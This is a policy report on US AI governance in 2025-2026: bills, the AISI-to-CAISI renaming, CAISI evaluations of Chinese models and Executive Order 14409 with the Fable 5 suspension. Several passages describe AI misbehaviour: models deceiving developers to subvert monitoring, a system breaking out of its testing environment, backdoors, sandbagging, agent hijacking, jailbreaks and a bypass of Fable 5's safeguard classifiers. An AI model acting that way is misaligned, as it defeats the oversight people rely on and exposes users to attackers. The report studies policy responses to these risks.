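On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They are nonbinding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) gives the seven areas:

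1. child protection
2. community impacts
3. intellectual property
4. free speech
5. innovation policy
6. workforce development
7. federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law

Like the House task force, the White House sorted AI by policy area. Its framework has no separate heading for catastrophic risk or national security. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists national security concerns after data centers, energy prices and scams. The recommended response, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. The White House also opposed new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The new agency in the Romney framework is therefore unlikely under this administration.

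### Catastrophic risk in the bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* combines policy areas with a definition of catastrophic risk. It has separate titles on frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Under the title on frontier models, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, by:

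- giving help with a CBRN weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading control" of its developer or user

The last item specifies that the model itself must do the evading, a point Executive Order 14110 left open. The harm threshold is quite low for a catastrophe. The crash of one airliner would exceed it, whereas the federal study of global catastrophic risks concerned events that could set back civilization. The low threshold makes the definition useful for regulation, since a government that waits for a threat to civilization may act too late.

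Many of these definitions resemble those in state laws on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. In exchange, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire licensed auditors, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum penalty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

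Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster and will probably bring $20 billion in benefits. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object because the company and its customers receive most of the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk. The auditors would also need a credible estimate of the probability of disaster, and the federal agencies that assessed infrastructure risks in 2024 could not supply such estimates even for more ordinary failures.

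The draft's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover job losses. The sponsors addressed them in the workforce title, through employment forecasts, new statistics, and a requirement that employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. These measures would help Congress notice a structural change but would not slow it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) keeps only the rules for frontier models and defines catastrophic risk more precisely. The harm must now come from a single incident, so a million small frauds would not count. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage, which excludes much of the cost of a financial crash. Information does not count as dangerous help if people can find it from a source other than a foundation model. Like the 2024 bill's baseline, this rule stops developers from excusing their own models by pointing to a competitor's.

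The bill also adds a model's deception of its developer to the list of critical safety incidents, if the model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Developers can therefore run such tests without filing an incident report each time one provokes deception, but an early warning from a test may not reach the government as an incident.

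"Loss of control" remains on the list without a definition. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and called this exactly the kind of incident that should not stay secret. But the company might not have to report it, because if staff could still shut the system down, the company could argue that it never lost control.

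The FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The new under secretary could raise these amounts and the computing threshold but not lower them. If more efficient training brought dangerous models below the computing threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

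## The 2025 shift from safety to security

CAISI, which Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have put in charge of frontier models, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The renaming was one of several steps the Trump administration took to move federal AI policy from "safety" to "security". It took most of them between January and July 2025, and none required a new law. The administration changed the wording of an order, a research agreement, a mission statement and a plan, and federal researchers took their subjects from the new wording. It never issued a single list of risks to replace Biden's.

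### An order about barriers and a speech about opportunity

Trump set the direction on 23 January 2025 in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "risk" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order. Biden had listed dangers for agencies to prevent, whereas Trump told them to look for policies that stood in the way of American leadership. The only defect in an AI system that Trump named was ideological bias, which he did not define. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

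On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit.

Vance's line became the best-known summary of the new policy, but the speech as a whole was less sweeping. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic account, quotes his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance also spoke at some length about the misuse of AI by foreign states. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile foreign adversaries of having "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech" and promised to block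 such efforts. His warning anticipated the tests of Chinese models that CAISI ran later that year.

### New instructions for research partners

In March 2025, NIST sent a new version of its standard research agreement to the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside partners, which included companies and universities. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a WIRED report, NIST had cut "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

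The second half of that request repeats Executive Order 14179 almost word for word. This made a research priority of a phrase the president had not defined, so the researchers had to work out what to measure. The old and new priorities call for different experiments. A researcher studying fairness might compare how often a lending model wrongly rejects Black and white applicants. One studying ideological bias might ask a chatbot for the best case for and against gun control and check whether the two answers are equally thorough.

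NIST also dropped two tasks from the agreement: developing tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and "labeling synthetic content". Provenance had been one of the four subjects of the Generative AI Profile, published eight months earlier. Members could still study fairness or fake images, but NIST had stopped asking for the results.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for another fourteen months, until NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026. The National (2026) reported that the change was made "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which are AI innovation and adoption. NIST said the change would help it carry out the president's action plan. The consortium's six new task groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI, so the renaming probably changed the technical work less than the March 2025 instructions did.

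### "Demonstrable risks"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulations imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to regulate anyone, so the complaint fits it poorly.

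CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It would remain industry's main contact for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations and write voluntary guidance. The Commerce Department wrote that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Biden's national security memorandum had assigned the institute those three subjects and a fourth, autonomy, which the June list omits. Because "such as" introduces the list, the institute could still work on autonomy, but an agency with a small staff will start with the subjects its department named.

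The word "demonstrable" does not explain why Commerce left autonomy off its list. Commerce did not say what it meant by the word, but it probably meant that a tester can show the danger in an experiment. Autonomy meets that standard, since a tester can check whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut. If Commerce instead meant that the harm has already happened, biological weapons would hardly belong on the list, since nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with a chatbot's help.

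The new tasks concerned foreign countries. CAISI would compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the spread of foreign systems, and look for "malign foreign influence" in them, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for most customers but insert a security hole whenever the project's files mention the US Navy. CAISI would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

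### What the AI Action Plan removed, added and kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists recommended actions for agencies and is the closest thing from that year to a full statement of which AI risks the administration recognized.

The best-known instruction is for NIST to revise its AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In the framework, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) appears under the "govern" function, as advice that organizations draw on diverse teams when they assess risks. The closest the framework comes to climate change is its advice to measure the environmental impact of training models. Misinformation appears mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity.

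The instruction does not mention harmful bias, privacy or safety, so NIST could delete the passage on diverse teams and keep fairness among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It may have to keep fairness, because the 2020 statute behind the framework requires NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness that include fairness and bias. The effect largely depends on how broadly NIST reads "DEI". A narrow reading would remove a few sentences, while a broad one could remove the advice to check whether a hiring tool works equally well for women and men. Discrimination in hiring would still be illegal, but an employer following the framework would have one fewer reminder to check for it.

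NIST does not appear to have published a revised text as of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction. The 2023 version is still in use, including the passages the White House wanted removed.

In its AI Action Plan, the White House gave CAISI the new task of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. It also asked for checks for backdoors and malign influence where Americans use adversaries' AI, including in critical infrastructure. Misleading content therefore remained a federal concern when a foreign government was behind it. Fake evidence also remained a concern, and the plan recommends helping courts detect deepfakes. But the government dropped the general category of misleading content, in which a false story about a vaccine counts as a harm whoever spreads it.

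The White House kept cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the risks it recognized, and added explosives. It wanted CAISI to test American frontier models for these dangers, partly because those models would show what capabilities adversaries would soon have. It also kept screening of synthetic DNA orders, a practice Biden had encouraged.

More surprisingly, the plan calls for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out why it gave an answer. Control researchers look for restraints that hold even if a model acts to evade them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, described this investment as central to the plan.

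These are among the main technical remedies for misalignment, but the White House gave a different reason for pursuing them. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, summarized that reason as the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. This is a good reason to fund much of the same research, but it doesn't lead anyone to ask whether an American company's model would resist being shut down, and the plan doesn't assign anyone to test for that.

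### Ideological bias as a federal risk

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed the order against "woke AI" that OMB later turned into contract terms. The order defined "ideological bias," which had previously been only a phrase in a policy statement, and set a penalty for it.

Trump described DEI as a "destructive" ideology that distorts facts about race and sex. *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) quotes part of this description. Trump's examples included an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the pope and Vikings. He then set the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these principles may have to pay for the removal of its model.

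This bias differs from the "harmful bias" in NIST's guidance. NIST considers a system biased if it works worse for some people, even if nobody meant it to. Trump's neutrality principle is about what developers do on purpose. They must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", as quoted in Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*. A résumé screener that learned from old hiring records to mark women down would be biased under NIST's definition but would not breach the neutrality principle. An image generator would breach the principle if its developer secretly told it to vary the race of historical figures, even if no user suffered any loss.

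Intent is difficult to test. An evaluator can show that a chatbot leans left on immigration but cannot tell from its answers whether the developer planned this or the model learned it from internet text. Trump made some allowance for this difficulty by telling OMB to "account for technical limitations" and "avoid over-prescription", as the law firm Fenwick noted. Because the rule exempts judgments that users can readily see, a developer can also comply by publishing the instructions it gives its model, so in practice the order may increase disclosure more than neutrality.

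ARI, which liked much of the action plan, warned that requiring agencies to buy only "objective" models could deepen partisan divisions. The risk is real because the order's examples all come from one political side. A later administration could keep the two principles, choose its own examples and hold vendors to those.

### The DeepSeek study

CAISI published its first major evaluation under the new mandate on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

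One set of tests measured agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

In another set of tests, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These percentages are stronger evidence than the hijacking ratio, because "12 times more likely" could mean 60 percent versus 5 percent, or 6 percent versus 0.5 percent, and a company deciding whether to use the model would treat those cases very differently.

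CAISI tested political content with what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called "politically sensitive questions". DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. Counting these requires someone to decide which statements are CCP narratives and which of those are misleading. Many cases are easy, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Others, such as the legal status of Taiwan, require a measurement agency to make a political judgment.

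According to other key findings, GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek's best model at 35 percent lower cost, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. The list of key findings includes no backdoor. Lutnick nevertheless said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a narrower conclusion, that these particular models were easy to manipulate and that anyone building an agent on them needed extra protection.

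### Later evaluations

CAISI kept the political test for a while. NIST reported that CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a "CCP alignment score" and compared it with GPT-5 and others. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

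The next full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), concerns a Chinese model that anyone can download. It reads more like an engineering document than the DeepSeek announcement did and covers different subjects.

| Subject | DeepSeek study, September 2025 | GLM-5.2 report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Similar to a US model released six months earlier |
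| Cyber ability | Best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks | Similar to a US model released four months earlier |
| Hijacking | 12 times likelier than US frontier models | Public attacks never succeeded |
| Jailbreaking | 94 percent compliance, against 8 percent | Moderately robust to public jailbreaks |
| Help with biology | Not among the key findings | Answered more sensitive questions than US models |
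| CCP narratives | Four times as many as US models | No section |
| Loss of control | Not among the key findings | No section |

CAISI dated GLM-5.2's abilities by placing models on a common scale. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower model has a 50 percent chance (odds of 1 to 1), the higher one has a 91 percent chance (odds of 10 to 1). The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

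In ExploitBench, the main cyber test, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available marks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and two other American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see their full ability. The public cannot switch off these safeguards, so the developers almost certainly helped.

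Whether GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request depended largely on how the tester worded it. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to make the same request, so a model that always refused would be useless to them. CAISI also cautioned that users can remove GLM-5.2's refusals because the model is open-weight. Its hacking ability is therefore a better guide to the danger than how often it refuses.

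In July CAISI (2026) also published, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that covers only cyber capabilities. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

### Agents and testing agreements

CAISI began working on agents before it was renamed. In early hijacking tests, which NIST now attributes to CAISI, staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, to attack agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About a year later, NIST still called hijacking a key focus. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used its own private test, in which software invents new attacks and refines them against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

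According to NIST, the center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies want to buy, and has published a document on the problems of monitoring AI systems after release. Both projects could help with misaligned agents as well as hacked ones, because a monitor should detect a strange bank transfer whatever its cause.

The government's access to unreleased models still depends on voluntary agreements. The AI Safety Institute signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 the trade publication DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the government early access. Under these agreements, CAISI could examine unreleased models from more frontier developers in 2026 than its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, ever could.

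In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a pause while officials carried out Trump's new order on frontier models, which gave the NSA a leading part in reviewing them. The article also described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should learn. Both articles relied on the Wall Street Journal.

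Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Budd, 2026). His office published the letter with a request that CAISI be free to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that good government research makes American companies more competitive by helping them build better models and tests.

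The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out after that, so the halt was not complete. But both assess Chinese models, and the GLM-5.2 report includes American ones only for comparison. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, criticized CAISI's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation" and asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements (Khanna, 2026). The missing section in the GLM-5.2 report fits the first complaint. If Khanna is right, the administration had stopped publishing results on a risk that its action plan had added a year earlier.

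By November the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and the next left after a few months. The Associated Press says the second resigned, while Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted both. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

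### Can the government measure these risks?

Supporters of the 2025 change argue that it narrowed the government's attention to dangers it is equipped to test and judge. In a statement that MacKenzie published, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and praised its attention to security vulnerabilities and to both domestic and foreign models. On this view, little of value was lost. Federal agencies employ experts on nerve agents and network intrusions, and no private laboratory could replace them because some of what they know is secret.

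CAISI's record largely supports the claim about measurement. Another laboratory could repeat the jailbreaking and ExploitBench tests to check CAISI's results. The biology results are weaker because CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong recipe would score as badly as a working one, so these tests make only part of the biological risk "demonstrable". The count of CCP narratives, the most political of the measures, depends most on the judgment of the person counting.

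The claim about competence is harder to defend, though CAISI does not lack expertise. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News contrasted it with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Car buyers can look up those results, and manufacturers can dispute them. Neither is possible when CAISI tests an American model and publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model did well or CAISI withheld a bad result. Some people quoted in the same story hoped that closer ties to the White House would bring the center more money and influence. They may, but a tester that answers to the president's staff will find it harder to publish bad results about a company the president favors.

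### Civil harms, and harm by or through a model

Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Such critics make two separate charges, and the evidence for them differs.

Critics say the government dropped civil harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. CAISI's DeepSeek findings and GLM-5.2 report include no tests for either. But the AI Safety Institute had not done much about these harms, and its 2024 guidance on misuse expressly left out bias. The main losses were in the consortium's research agreement and possibly in the coming revision of the AI RMF. OMB's high-impact rules still protect some people from bad government decisions, although they no longer require agencies to test for disparities between groups. The critics are right about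 the direction of federal policy, but the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI is a weak example of it.

The other criticism is that "security" conflates harm that a person causes by using or attacking a model with harm that arises from the model's own behavior. The DeepSeek study does combine both kinds. It covers agents that outsiders hijack, chatbots that malicious users jailbreak, and models that repeat party narratives unprompted because of their training. The remedies have little in common. A company can screen what its agent reads, and a developer can strengthen refusals, but a user who wants honest answers about Chinese history may need another model.

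The blurring matters most for covert behavior. Commerce told CAISI to look for it in adversaries' systems, where the presumed cause is a foreign government. A misaligned American model could also hide an action from its operator or deliberately do badly on a test, without any government causing it. Many of the tests would be identical, since a tester can look for hidden behavior without knowing its cause. Yet CAISI's mandate requires them only for foreign models.

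In mid-2025, an official could have defended that limit by saying that no American model had done anything of the kind outside a laboratory. By September 2026, ABC News reports, Trump was asking companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control. That danger was now as demonstrable as any on Commerce's list. Because the words "such as" leave the list open, CAISI could have added the danger without a new order or law, but none of its published evaluations does so.

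## Executive Order 14409: frontier models defined by cyber capability

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a class of "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its ability to carry out cyberattacks exceeds a secret government threshold. Until then Trump's policy had been to remove barriers to AI development, and one model from Anthropic was a major reason for the change.

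### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-day flaws, weaknesses that a program's makers don't yet know about. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely turned them into working attacks. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), Mythos did both in every major operating system and web browser, with no human help after the first prompt. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and 181 usable attacks that the model built from flaws in Firefox.

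Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could repair their software first. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough coding model will also have built one that is good at hacking, even if it didn't intend to.

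In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the problem. The office was considering a rule requiring the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments use them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models without letting it block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

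Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected. The draft had asked companies for access up to 90 days before release. The version he signed in June cut this to 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

### How section 3 works

The rules for frontier models are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order. Suppose a company is training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. If the company chose to take part at every stage, the process would run roughly as follows:

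1. The company asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. It can do this while the model is still under development.
2. Officials assess the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
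4. If it qualifies, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The company and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although many accounts describe them as a period before public release. If partners are to receive the model on 1 October, the government's access begins on 1 September at the earliest, and the public launch could come weeks after the partners start work.

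The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, and notes that the NSA director works within the Defense Department rather than a civilian regulator or standards agency. The government has no deadline for answering a company's inquiry and has to share its assessments only "as appropriate". A developer would have trouble contesting a designation without seeing the standard.

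The order also does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. Section 3 gives officials no power to delay a release, and Trump ruled out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that this promise conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The promise also applies only to actions under section 3, and Wilson Sonsini noted that it leaves export controls untouched.

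In the same order, Trump told CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defense tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The skills that make these models dangerous in criminals' hands can also help such organizations defend themselves.

### What changed from the 2023 definition

| | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
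|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Threshold | 10^26 training operations, published | Set by a classified benchmark |
| Who applies it | The company, by counting operations | The NSA director, after an assessment |
| Company's duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None, but it may offer access |
| What the government receives | Information about the model | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
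| Open-weight models | Included | Excluded, according to reports on the August framework |

Trump's benchmark measures a dangerous skill directly, so it can identify a small, efficient model that Biden's computing threshold would have missed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a sounder basis for reviewing models than the one in the 2023 order. Government testers with access to the model can also look for problems that its developer missed or did not report.

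These advantages depend on companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

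On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

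The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

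On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce dropped its license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

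The legal basis for the suspension was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

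It is also unclear whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot has received an export. The rules cover the release of technology, and the user sees neither the model's weights nor its source code. Commerce could answer that foreign developers extract some of the technology through distillation, in which they train their own model on another model's answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the same rules do not control the release of object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) to foreigners, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

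None of this relied on the process in section 3, whose benchmark was not due until August. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

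In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

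### The framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the administration had finished it on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers expected to be able to read the framework. The official told Axios that although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

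Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who attended meetings at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

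Taken literally, this wording is broader than the order because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order directs officials to measure only cyber skill. It is also narrower because "closed-source" excludes models whose weights anyone can download, which the order does not exclude.

The framework reportedly has stricter rules for handling a model than for choosing one. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment where fewer employees could use it and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

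Excluding open models is hard to reconcile with the danger that prompted the order, because their safeguards are the easiest to remove. An American company could also avoid review by publishing its model openly. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, and critics quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) think the framework's exemption for open models could help Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, since it relies on cooperation before release and Chinese laboratories have little reason to cooperate. He expected the government to deal with these models through rules on access and purchasing. His reply addresses the criticism about China but does not explain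 why the framework exempts American open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

There is little public evidence of how officials have used the framework. The publicly known reviews all came before it. They covered Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google showed to the government before releasing it in July. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Outsiders cannot tell from such a launch whether the NSA designated the model or what reviewers found.

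Even companies involved in the process lacked a clear rule. In September, a source described the definition to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The companies were working largely from memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final text. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

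### Gold Eagle

Models like Mythos find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Trump therefore also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches to fix them. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and open-source software providers are taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

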